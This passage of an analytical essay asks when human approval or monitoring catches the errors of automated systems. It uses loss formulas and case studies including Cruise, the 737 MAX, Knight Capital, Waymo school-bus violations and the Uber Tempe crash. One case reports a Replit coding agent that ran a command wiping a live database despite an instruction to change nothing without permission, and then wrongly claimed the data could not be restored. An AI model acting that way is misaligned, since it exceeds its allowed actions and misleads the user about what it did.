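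Srivastava and Sah expect harm to rise more steeply with automation for vehicles and surgical robots than for content recommendation, where people can correct errors afterwards. This fits the premise about repair, but they don't claim to have measured it. To test it, they want at least 500 recorded incidents, at least 75 of them from systems with little automation, and a count of all the deployments from which the incidents came. Without that count, a high number of incidents among highly automated systems might mean only that there are a lot of those systems.

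The most important assumption is that automation doesn't change the error rate. If that is true, then for a given number of decisions, any rise in the loss per error also raises the total loss. Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that the assumption can fail. Companies may test a system more thoroughly before letting it run without approval, which would lower its error rate, or a system that handles more cases may encounter more unusual ones, which would raise it. In the lending example, the loss per error is 5.7 times as high without review, so the total loss would fall if the error rate fell by more than a factor of 5.7. Only measurements can show whether that happens in a given field.

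The accuracy of the machine and the strength of oversight can affect each other, even when they are treated as separate investments. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation whose reviewers work alongside an automated checker. In its numerical illustration, a more informative checker raises the share of errors detected from 86.8 to 99.3 per cent while it works, but the organisation then has less reason to keep its reviewers in practice. When the checker first fails, they catch 21.5 per cent of errors, compared with 75 per cent with the less informative checker.

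A reviewer's workload matters too. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) includes a penalty for each case that a machine refers to a person, and a penalty for the person's mistakes that can vary with the number of cases. If the lender sends all 1,000 applications to staff who can read only 200 carefully, they will probably catch a smaller share of the errors than they did with 200.

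### A 98 per cent chance from one event

Srivastava and Sah also apply their formula to Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after it installed faulty software. They estimate that the firm could have lost at most $500 million and that a failure had a 90 per cent chance of causing harm. They then write

$440 million ≈ P(*F*) × 0.9 × $500 million

and conclude that each installation of new software had about a 98 per cent chance of failing.

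This confuses a loss that happened with an expected loss, which is an average over all the possible outcomes. Suppose a fire does $440,000 of damage to a house worth $500,000. Dividing the damage by the value in the same way would put the chance of a fire that year at 88 per cent. A trading firm with a 98 per cent chance of failure at each software update would probably have failed at its first. One failure is compatible with a chance of 1 per cent or of 50 per cent, and people study Knight's installation because it failed.

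The mistake affects the advice that follows. Srivastava and Sah calculate that stronger oversight, which they assume would let only 15 per cent of failures turn into harm, would have cut the expected loss by about 83 per cent, to $74 million. A lower chance of failure would leave that percentage much the same but reduce the amount of money saved. If the chance was 1 per cent, the expected loss was $4.5 million per installation, and oversight would have saved $3.75 million. They describe the return as dramatic, but they also suppose that oversight might cost $1 million to $5 million a year, so the decision could be close for a firm that made one such installation a year.

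### Adding wrong rejections

A reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. Srivastava and Sah's formula would then give an expected loss of zero, although the lender would have stopped lending. Less extreme reviewers can also nearly always catch more errors by rejecting more good decisions. In Gan and Gan's illustration, the unpractised reviewers catch 21.5 per cent of errors when they wrongly reject 5 per cent of sound work. If they wrongly rejected 20 per cent, they would catch 50.6 per cent of errors with no more skill.

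Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, give a simple criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The criterion requires the chance that each misses a real failure, the chance that each raises a false alarm, the benefits and harms of right and wrong decisions, and how likely a failure was in the first place.

These inputs lead to a short calculation. Let *p* be the prior chance of a failure, *m* the chance of missing one, and *f* the chance of a false alarm when nothing is wrong. There are four possible outcomes, each with a value *V*. The expected value of using a given detector is

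*p*[(1 − *m*)*V*(hit) + *mV*(miss)] + (1 − *p*)[(1 − *f*)*V*(correct pass) + *fV*(false alarm)].

Work this out for the person and for the machine, and choose whichever has the higher value. To see what drives the choice, let *B* be the benefit of catching a failure instead of missing it, *V*(hit) − *V*(miss), and let *K* be the cost of a false alarm compared with a correct pass, *V*(correct pass) − *V*(false alarm). The person is the better choice if

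*p*(*m*(machine) − *m*(person))*B* > (1 − *p*)(*f*(person) − *f*(machine))*K*.

The left side is what the person gains by missing fewer failures, and the right side is what she loses by raising more false alarms. When failures are rare, *p* is small and the right side can easily be larger, as it was for the agent that spoiled correct steps while checking its own work.

Someone has to choose the value of each outcome. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), which applies the same four outcomes to weapons, gives the example of setting a very high cost for classifying a civilian as a legitimate target. It also allows the outcomes to have different values for the person and the machine, so the two may classify a case differently even when they have the same information.

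Sheridan and Parasuraman note that their method can also compare different modes of automation, so it can compare the lender's two arrangements. A "failure" is now a wrong decision by the software. Without review the lender misses 85 per cent of these and has no false alarms. With review it misses 15 per cent. Suppose that reviewers also overturn 5 per cent of the software's correct decisions, and that each of these mistakes costs the lender $2,000 in lost business. At an error rate of 3 per cent, review gains

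0.03 × (0.85 − 0.15) × $50,000 = $1,050

per decision from the errors it stops, and loses

0.97 × 0.05 × $2,000 = $97

from good decisions that it overturns. After the $100 fee, the lender is still $853 ahead. But the error rate above which review pays has doubled, from 0.29 to 0.57 per cent. At 0.1 per cent, reviewers would prevent $35 of harm per decision and cause $100 of it, so the lender would be better off without them even if they worked for free. The reviewer who rejects everything would cost $1,940 per decision in lost business, more than the $1,275 that the lender loses with no review at all.

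### Adding delay

A correct approval can still come too late to be useful. Srivastava and Sah include "slower processing" in the lender's $100,000 but don't estimate the cost of each day of waiting. A designer using Sheridan and Parasuraman's criterion could account for delay by valuing a late hit less than a prompt one.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that lacks information it needs for a task and can either search for it or ask a person. The agent pays one fee to ask, another for the answer, and a further cost for each period it waits. The best policy is to search until a certain number of attempts have failed and then ask. In one example, the agent should ask at once if the fee for asking is 1.5 units or less, after three failed searches if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. The lender could count the cost of waiting for approval in the same way. If an answer takes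 two days on average and each day costs the lender $20 because some customers go elsewhere, a review costs an average of $40 on top of the reviewer's time.

In an emergency, delay can matter more than any other factor. In *Adaptive Automation*, Inagaki (2003) describes his analysis of an engine failure during takeoff. Below a speed called V1, the pilot should stop the aircraft. From V1 onwards, the pilot should continue the takeoff and make an emergency landing. The pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand it, decide and begin to brake. The alert may be false, the pilot may misread the situation or hesitate, and a late decision adds its own risk.

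By comparing expected losses, Inagaki proved that the pilot should make the decision in some situations and the computer in others. The pilot should have authority when the aircraft is far below V1. The computer should have it when the aircraft has almost reached V1 and the pilot may hesitate because it is unclear whether the engine has failed. Between those speeds, the answer depends on the situation. He also showed that pilots could keep authority throughout only if the display were redesigned to show "Go" or "Abort", so that they didn't have to work out what an engine failure meant at their current speed. In experiments he ran with two colleagues, decisions were less accurate with improved displays alone than when authority passed between the pilot and the computer.

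## Errors that take effect at once and errors that repeat

The pilot in Inagaki's takeoff example has a second or two to decide. Other machines give a person much more time, or almost none. According to the argument about human approval, a machine that doesn't need it carries out its wrong outputs, causes harm that nobody can fully undo, and may repeat the same error. Five well-documented cases test these claims.

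| Case | Wrong prediction | Action | Time for a person to step in | Harm | Room for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise robotaxi, 2023 | It had been in a side impact | Pulled over with a pedestrian underneath | A few seconds once it moved | Severe injuries | Yes, while it stood still |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | The nose was too high | Pushed the nose down repeatedly | Seconds for each push, minutes in all | 346 deaths | Doubtful in a real stall |
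| Replit coding agent, 2025 | Probably that the database was empty | Wiped live data | None once the command ran | Lost records, later restored | Yes |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Completed orders were still open | Kept on trading | 45 minutes in all, under a millisecond per trade | More than $460 million | Not for each trade |
| Waymo and school buses, 2025–26 | The car was blocking the bus | Drove past it | Nearly a minute in one case | No collisions reported | Yes |

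Like the accidents that Sheridan and Nadler reviewed, these cases can show how an error turns into harm, but not how often it does.

### A robotaxi that pulled over

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Cruise's November 2023 recall report to NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, explains that the software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi tried to pull out of traffic and dragged the woman about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

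A driverless car normally reaches a minimal risk condition by pulling over, but in this case pulling over caused some of the damage.

The taxi reached 7.7 miles an hour while pulling over, according to the engineering firm Exponent's analysis in the 2024 report on the crash that the law firm Quinn Emanuel prepared for Cruise. At that speed a car covers 20 feet in under two seconds, so the whole movement probably took only a few seconds. A remote employee with a veto would have had to notice, understand and stop the movement in that time.

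Approval would have been easier to fit in here, because the taxi was standing still when its software decided to move, and waiting another minute would mainly have kept a lane blocked. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. It also found that one of the taxi's side cameras had the woman's feet and lower legs in view until the final stop, so a person who saw that picture could have refused to let the taxi move.

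Cruise estimated that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The error was very rare but very harmful, and the risk depends on both its frequency and its severity. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software to keep them stationary after a collision like this one.

### One faulty sensor

Boeing's 737 MAX had a program called MCAS that pushed the aircraft's nose down when the wings met the air at too steep an angle, which can lead to a stall. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. Indonesia's accident investigators found in their 2019 final report that on Lion Air flight 610, on 29 October 2018, the sensor in use gave readings about 21 degrees too high. As a result, MCAS moved the tail to bring the nose down during a normal climb.

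The pilots used a switch to bring the nose back up. MCAS paused for five seconds and pushed it down again. This happened more than twenty times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 a faulty sensor reading set off the same program on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and 157 people died.

Each push was reversible, and the Lion Air pilots reversed most of them, but the program kept acting on the same wrong reading until the pilots lost control. Although repetition and irreversibility are separate premises in the argument, in this case repetition made the harm irreversible.

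The Lion Air flight lasted about twelve minutes, but the pilots had only seconds to respond each time MCAS pushed the nose down. American certification guidance assumed that pilots would react to such a fault within four seconds. According to the House transportation committee's *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew were trying to diagnose a program they didn't know existed.

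The evening before the crash, a different crew caught the error while flying the same aircraft with the same fault. They had a third pilot in the cockpit. They cut the power to the motor that moves the tail, flew on by hand and landed safely. The machine made the same error on both flights, but 189 people died in the second.

Requiring pilots to approve each push would have left the aircraft flyable if nobody answered, but MCAS was meant to act close to a stall, when pilots have little attention to spare. Boeing's redesign, which the American regulator accepted in 2020, does not require their approval. MCAS now compares both sensors and switches itself off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, and it acts only once for each high reading. Like the ETCS system that limits a train's speed, the second sensor provides an automatic check without sharing the error it is meant to catch.

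### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent made by Replit. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it ran a command that wiped the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

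It is less clear here than in the other cases which prediction was wrong. In the exchanges Lemkin published, the agent's output attributed the command to database queries that had returned no results. A language model's explanation of its own action is also text the model generates, and it may not describe what caused the action.

The command could safely have waited for approval until Lemkin next looked at his screen. He had told the agent to get his approval for each decision, but the agent might or might not follow that instruction, and nothing in the software blocked the command until he agreed. By contrast, a nurse who must press a button before the pump can change the dose has a real approval step, even if she uses it badly.

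The loss was smaller than it first seemed, because Lemkin was able to restore the database. The agent had predicted that this would be impossible. This was a second wrong prediction, and believing it might have done him more harm than the deletion, because he would have had to rebuild the records by hand. Masad said that Replit kept backups and had begun to separate each customer's test database from the live one. With that change, the same command would destroy only test data.

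The claim that nobody can undo the harm is weakest in this case. The harm could be undone because somebody had made a copy before the error, which isn't possible when the harm is to a pedestrian or the people on an aircraft.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

In an October 2013 order, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, described what went wrong at Knight Capital and put the firm's loss at more than $460 million. The $440 million in Srivastava and Sah's calculation matches the firm's early estimate.

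Knight used a program to split customers' large "parent" orders into small "child" orders and send them to the stock exchanges. In July 2012 it installed a new version on seven of its eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new version reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on. When the market opened on 1 August, orders with that setting reached the eighth server and started the old function.

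Power Peg was supposed to stop when it had bought or sold enough shares to complete the parent order. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted these shares and had not tested Power Peg afterwards. The old function therefore treated completed orders as open and kept sending child orders. It made over 4 million trades from 212 parent orders in 45 minutes, or nearly 19,000 for each parent order.

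That is about 1,500 trades a second, too many for a person to approve one at a time. A person could have approved the 212 parent orders, at one every 13 seconds, but that would not have stopped the error, because there was nothing wrong with the customers' orders.

A person could have caught the error earlier. The SEC found that no second technician checked the installation and that Knight had no written rule requiring such a check. Before the market opened, Knight's system also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

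After noticing the error, Knight's staff spread it while trying to fix it. As the losses mounted, they guessed that the new version was to blame and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly. The old function then started on those servers as well.

### Two cars and one pickup truck

Knight's program repeated its error on a few machines. A fleet can repeat one across thousands, because every car runs the same software.

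Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) describes a small example of an error that repeated. On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a backwards-facing pickup that sat at an angle across two lanes. A Waymo car wrongly predicted where the pickup would go and hit it. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car made the same wrong prediction and hit the same pickup.

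Nobody was hurt, and neither car had a passenger. Two human drivers might also have hit the pickup, but the first one's mistake would have been little help in predicting what the second would do. The second collision was much easier to foresee here because both cars ran the same program in nearly the same situation. Waymo began installing a correction nine days later and finished on 12 January 2024.

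### School buses in Austin

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended, and wait until the children are clear. Starting in autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do so.

Waymo explained the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's software has a feature that keeps the car out of the way of priority vehicles such as buses. A version released on 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet had by mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend. After the update, when a car had stopped or was stopping for a school bus, the software sometimes calculated that the car was blocking the bus. The car then drove on to let the bus through, although the bus was not about to move.

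On 22 September a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped at a side street beside a school bus, then drove around the front of the bus and down its far side, passing close to children who were getting off. The public learned of the incident from a video, and the regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation on 17 October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA listed only this incident but reasoned that there had very likely been others, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

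The Austin school district has cameras on its buses to catch drivers who pass them illegally. After the Atlanta case, it searched the footage for Waymo cars and found violations. In *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, an assistant chief of the district's police told Fox 7 Austin that none of the bus drivers had reported them, so a district without cameras might have counted none.

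By 20 November the district had found 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its school buses, an average of 1.5 a week. Its lawyers listed them in a letter to Waymo, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). In one, a car drove past the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it had fixed the fault. Four days later Topka, NHTSA's head of defect investigations, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025) whether it would comply, whether it had a software fix and whether it planned a recall.

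Waymo decided on a software fix on 30 October and installed it between 5 and 17 November. In early December it announced a recall and said it would not suspend service during school hours, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The recall, filed on 10 December, covered 3,067 vehicles, which needed no further work because they all had the new software by then. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and of no collisions.

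There was usually time for someone to step in. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* quotes an account of one case in which a school bus had been standing with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute before the Waymo car passed it. Waiting would have delayed the car's passenger only briefly.

Waymo would also have had enough remote assistants to require that one of them agree before any car passed a stopped school bus. Its safety chief told senators that its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week without incident, according to techyes' *Senate hearing autonomous vehicles robotaxi waymo tesla legislation* (2026). If the number is 5,000, all within the roughly 40 hours a week that the Austin district named, the whole fleet has about two encounters a minute, and Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty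 at any time.

### The wrong answer of 12 January

Something close to that rule was in place in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026, but an automated car still passed a school bus that was loading students. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

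At about 7:55 a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up students. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth car passed while it waited for a reply. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the extended stop signs, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus illegally, five of them ordinary passenger cars, and none hit anyone.

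The car acted correctly until a person gave it a wrong answer, which it then followed. In the Cruise and Replit cases, by contrast, the machine made the error and a person might have stopped it. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, and the car's software might have driven on even if nobody had replied.

The exchange was also not quite per-decision approval, because the assistant was answering a factual question about the bus, not giving the car permission to pass it. An assistant who answers such a question may not consider that "No" can send the car past a line of children. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), Waymo explains that the car's software determines whether to use an assistant's advice and can reject a suggested path that it calculates to be unsafe. This check protects against bad advice only when the software has better information than the assistant, and here the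 software had requested help because it was uncertain.

According to the same letter, an exchange typically lasts seconds, and the assistant can then take a request from another car. Waymo judges its assistants on accuracy and speed. No published evidence so far shows that haste caused the mistake in Novi, but the car was stationary, so a slower answer would have done little harm.

### Did the fix work?

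The district told Waymo in its November letter that five of the 19 violations had happened after 5 November, when Waymo assured it that a software update was in place. Waymo didn't finish installing the update until 17 November, so some of those five cars may have been running the old version, and the violations don't prove that the update failed.

Later violations are better evidence, such as one on 1 December, two weeks after every car had the update. In early December the district lent Waymo seven school buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two of its cars. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed the test (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). By mid-January the total number of violations was 24.

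That is five more violations in eight weeks, and school was in session for about five of those weeks. The rate had dropped from 1.5 violations a week to roughly one per school week. With numbers this small, the drop could be chance, and if it was real, the update removed only part of the problem.

The violations may have had more than one cause. In its report, Waymo attributes them to a software version that most cars received in mid-September, and gives 22 September as the first known event. But the Austin footage shows violations from the first week of classes in August, and a spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that Atlanta's schools had counted nine since May. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on automated vehicle safety for about 30 years, notes in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that in many of the videos the car never visibly slows down, whereas Waymo described cars that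 stopped, or began to, and then set off again. The wrong answer from Michigan is another cause, which no change to the prediction software would have corrected.

NHTSA opened a new investigation, called a recall query, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) gives the date as 6 November 2026. The regulator wants to know whether Waymo's update was an adequate fix and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents it knows of happened after Waymo finished installing the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

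"Most" is hard to interpret because NHTSA is keeping the total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out. The faulty version was in wide use for about nine weeks before the update, and far more time has passed since. Even if most incidents came after the update, the weekly rate could have fallen a good deal.

Waymo responds that it has received no school bus citations since March 2026, a statement St-Pierre (2026) also reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*. Schools close for the summer, so the claim covers the end of one school year and about twelve weeks of the next. At the autumn 2025 rate, Austin alone would have recorded about 18 violations in those twelve weeks, so the improvement is large if the claim is right. However, citations undercount violations. Waymo's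 recall report linked only 12 citations to the fault, and by then the district had documented more violations than that in Austin alone.

### One fix for every copy

Waymo's defenders can reply that shared software spreads corrections as easily as errors. Once Waymo had its update, it installed it in 3,067 cars in twelve days, and no owner had to visit a garage. No one can correct human drivers this way. Before Austin's school district put cameras on its 519 buses, drivers illegally passed the buses 10,000 to 12,000 times a year. Even with the cameras and many fines, they still do so a little over 7,000 times a year.

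How much the reply is worth depends on how long a working correction takes. Let *N* be the number of cars, *λ* the number of times a week each one meets the situation, *q* the chance that it then makes the error, and *T* the number of weeks until a correction works. The expected number of repeats is

*NλqT*.

In Austin, *Nλq* was about 1.5 a week, and *T* was eight weeks from the first event that Waymo knew of to the end of the installation, which gives 12 violations. If the first correction had worked, the violations would have stopped there, but they continued until at least January and perhaps until March. According to the argument about approval, an error may repeat before anyone notices it. In Austin, the violations also continued for at least two months after Waymo, the school district and NHTSA had all noticed them.

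Koopman thinks human drivers have a better record around school buses than Waymo's cars. About 200 Waymo cars in Austin had 24 violations, or 12 for every 100 cars, while he puts the figure for human drivers at about 1 in 100. But a robotaxi is on the road most of the day, and if it spends twelve times as long near school buses as a private car does, that would explain the whole difference. A fair comparison would count violations per bus encountered, and nobody has published that figure for both groups.

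He also cites the district's police, who say that about 98 per cent of drivers fined for passing a bus were not fined again that term. He infers that people learn from a fine, whereas the fleet's violations continued. The figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because if only about 1 driver in 100 is caught in a term, hardly anyone would be caught twice even if fines had no effect. The fall in violations after the cameras were installed is better evidence that drivers learn.

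Software updates can also introduce errors that later updates have to correct. By Waymo's account, the August version caused the school bus fault, and it reached the cars the same way the correction did. In *Written Testimony*, Waymo's safety chief (Peña, 2026) describes how the company approves new versions: specialists test the software with twelve methods, a committee of senior staff makes a recommendation, and a board of three executives decides. This is a serious check, but each approval covers millions of later decisions that nobody sees, and any error the board misses reaches every car. A second technician's review, which Knight did not have, would have been the same kind of check.

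Two failed corrections also make it harder to believe that the third worked. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks how anyone outside the company can know that a fault is gone when the company says so. Austin is unusually well placed to check, because its buses carry cameras that Waymo doesn't control. Most cities would have to rely on Waymo's own monitoring or on passers-by filming with their phones.

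A company can reduce *λ* while it works on *T*. Koopman argues that Waymo should have treated stopped school buses as outside its operational design domain until it could handle them, by avoiding bus routes at school times or putting safety drivers back in the cars. Waymo took that approach with another fault in 2026. After its cars had trouble around construction zones, it restricted driving on freeways, installed new software from 16 June and began to return to freeways on 25 June, according to a recall report published by NHTSA (2026). The restriction gave the cars fewer chances to repeat the error while Waymo corrected it. Shepardson (2026) reports in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that the Austin district had asked for a similar restriction during school hours, and Waymo refused. The bus on East Oltorf Street was loading students at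 7:55 in the morning, within the hours when the district had wanted the cars off the road.

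## Whether human approvers and monitors catch errors

The remote assistant who wrongly cleared a Waymo car to pass a school bus had only one simple question to answer. But one wrong answer is weak evidence of how often such assistants are right. The argument about approval depends on the catch rate, which is the share of wrong decisions that a person would have stopped.

Approvers and monitors need separate error-catching rates because people fail at the two tasks in different ways. The usual danger is that an approver agrees to a request without checking it, or that a monitor, who gets no requests, isn't watching. We can therefore learn little about loan officers, who approve decisions, from a study of drivers, who monitor a system.

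### Eighteen experiments with more and less automation

In a 2014 meta-analysis, Linda Onnasch and three colleagues pooled 18 experiments, mostly simulations of tasks such as air traffic control and running an industrial process. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers counted a system as more automated if it did more within one of four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, carrying it out) or took over a later stage.

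They summarised the results with *Kendall's tau*, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how well two rankings agree. Take every possible pair of systems in an experiment. A pair is concordant if people did better with the more automated system, and discordant if they did worse. If there are no ties,

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs.

An experiment with four systems has six pairs of systems to compare. If people did better with the more automated system in five pairs and worse in one, then τ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

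| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Manual performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

*Situation awareness* is a person's grasp of what the system and its surroundings are doing. If there were no ties, a tau of 0.51 would mean that people did better with the more automated system in about three out of four pairs, and a tau of −0.34 would mean that they did worse in about two out of three. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall.

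Tau measures how consistent the direction of an effect is, not how large the effect is. Onnasch and colleagues ranked two systems differently only when the experiment had found a statistically significant difference between them. A small difference therefore counts the same as a large one, and a real difference that a small experiment failed to detect counts as a tie.

The harms were most likely when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In experiments that compared these two kinds of system, tau for manual performance after a breakdown was −0.90. The proposed explanation is that people who choose the action themselves have to keep track of the situation. Per-decision approval belongs with the systems that choose, because the machine has already picked an action and the person only agrees or refuses. But the −0.90 seems to come from just two experiments, and two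 of the meta-analysis's authors co-wrote both, so the evidence for this distinction is promising but not conclusive.

None of the three measures is the rate at which people catch errors. When the automation in these experiments failed, people had to do the whole job by hand, which is more like taking over a Level 3 car than spotting one wrong decision. Situation awareness is closer to a measure of catching errors, since Onnasch and colleagues treated missing a failure or following wrong advice as a sign that a person had lost track of the situation.

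Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the results apply to real control rooms. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. They compared these four with their own experiment, in which licensed nuclear operators worked in a full-scale simulator with four levels of automated procedures. Most of the correlations (taus) were zero. In their own experiment, more automation did not change routine performance, and the operators' awareness improved.

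But many cells in that comparison are empty. Only one of the five experiments, which tested air traffic controllers, appears to have measured manual performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect. Another tested airline pilots. Onnasch and colleagues cite it as a case where more automation helped when it worked and hurt when it failed, but Jamieson and Skraaning's table lists only the benefit. The evidence for the lumberjack effect is reasonable for students on tasks they learned in a few hours, but there is too little evidence to show whether the effect exists for professionals.

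### Watching a machine that is nearly always right

The best-known argument that people make poor monitors predates all of these experiments and comes from *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. When a computer controls a chemical plant or an aircraft, the operators have to watch the computer and take over if it goes wrong. Bainbridge argued that automation makes both jobs harder.

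The first difficulty is attention. Bainbridge, citing experiments from around 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm therefore has to detect problems, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but she pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

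Operators who no longer control the plant by hand also lose skill, yet they have to take over when something unusual has happened and the job needs more skill than normal. They also lack up-to-date knowledge of the plant's state. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who must react to a sudden failure doesn't have that time. A good automatic controller can even hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to correct.

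Her deepest objection is that a company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. If the computer processes more factors than the operator can, and does so faster, the operator can't retrace its decisions as it makes them and can judge only whether they look acceptable.

Bainbridge argued her case without measuring how often people catch errors, and she went too far in calling sustained attention "impossible". In the experiments she relied on, people's detection got worse within half an hour but did not stop. To address some of the problems, she suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time each shift or practise on a simulator. She added that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

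### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an employee sat behind the wheel to monitor it. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how both the car and the employee erred.

The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted that she would walk into the car's path. With 1.2 seconds left, it calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed the software to delay hard braking for one second at that point, partly in case of a false alarm and partly to let the employee take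 control.

Her phone was streaming a television programme, and video from inside the car shows that she spent nearly a third of the trip looking towards it. She was looking down until about a second before the impact, and she began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before the impact, with the woman in plain view on the straight road ahead. The NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped in time. It concluded that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

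The employee had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself. The NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of *automation complacency*, a decline in attention after a machine has worked well for a long time. It also blamed Uber, which had a camera pointing at its operators but did not supervise them adequately.

Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, because its radar could interfere with Uber's own. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of how the woman might have walked, and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, so they overstate the system's performance, but they suggest that it would have been a better monitor that night than the person was.

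The Tempe crash alone isn't enough to estimate how often human monitors catch errors. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash, and their operators may have corrected many errors that never appeared in an accident report. But the crash does show that a company can't rely on a monitor to catch errors just because it has put one in the car.

### Drivers of Level 2 cars

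Drivers of Level 2 cars also have to monitor the automation, but without a test operator's training. According to the NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM*, the agency investigated four crashes of cars in partial automation between May 2016 and March 2019, three of which were fatal.

A 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, followed 14 people, none of whom crashed, as they drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. Over roughly 12,000 miles with the system on, the cars issued 3,858 warnings to pay attention, or about one every three miles. The system checks for a hand on the wheel, and drivers soon learned to touch the wheel before a warning escalated, but this did not make them more attentive between warnings.

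In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.9 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving. It had six reports of cars that ran a red light at an intersection with the system on and then crashed. A driver should have been watching the road in each case, and NHTSA said it would examine whether drivers had any warning or enough time to react. Crash reports leave out cases where the driver braked in time, so they show that Level 2 drivers miss some serious errors but not what share they miss.

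### Answering a machine that asks

A person who must approve each of a machine's decisions can still accept a wrong one. Psychologists call the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of one's own checks *automation bias*. It produces errors of omission, when a person overlooks a problem the machine didn't flag, and errors of commission, when a person follows a wrong recommendation. Requiring approval for each decision guards only against errors of commission.

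Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists for errors of commission in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). The radiologists sorted breast X-rays into standard categories of suspicion. Each image came with a suggested category, which they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

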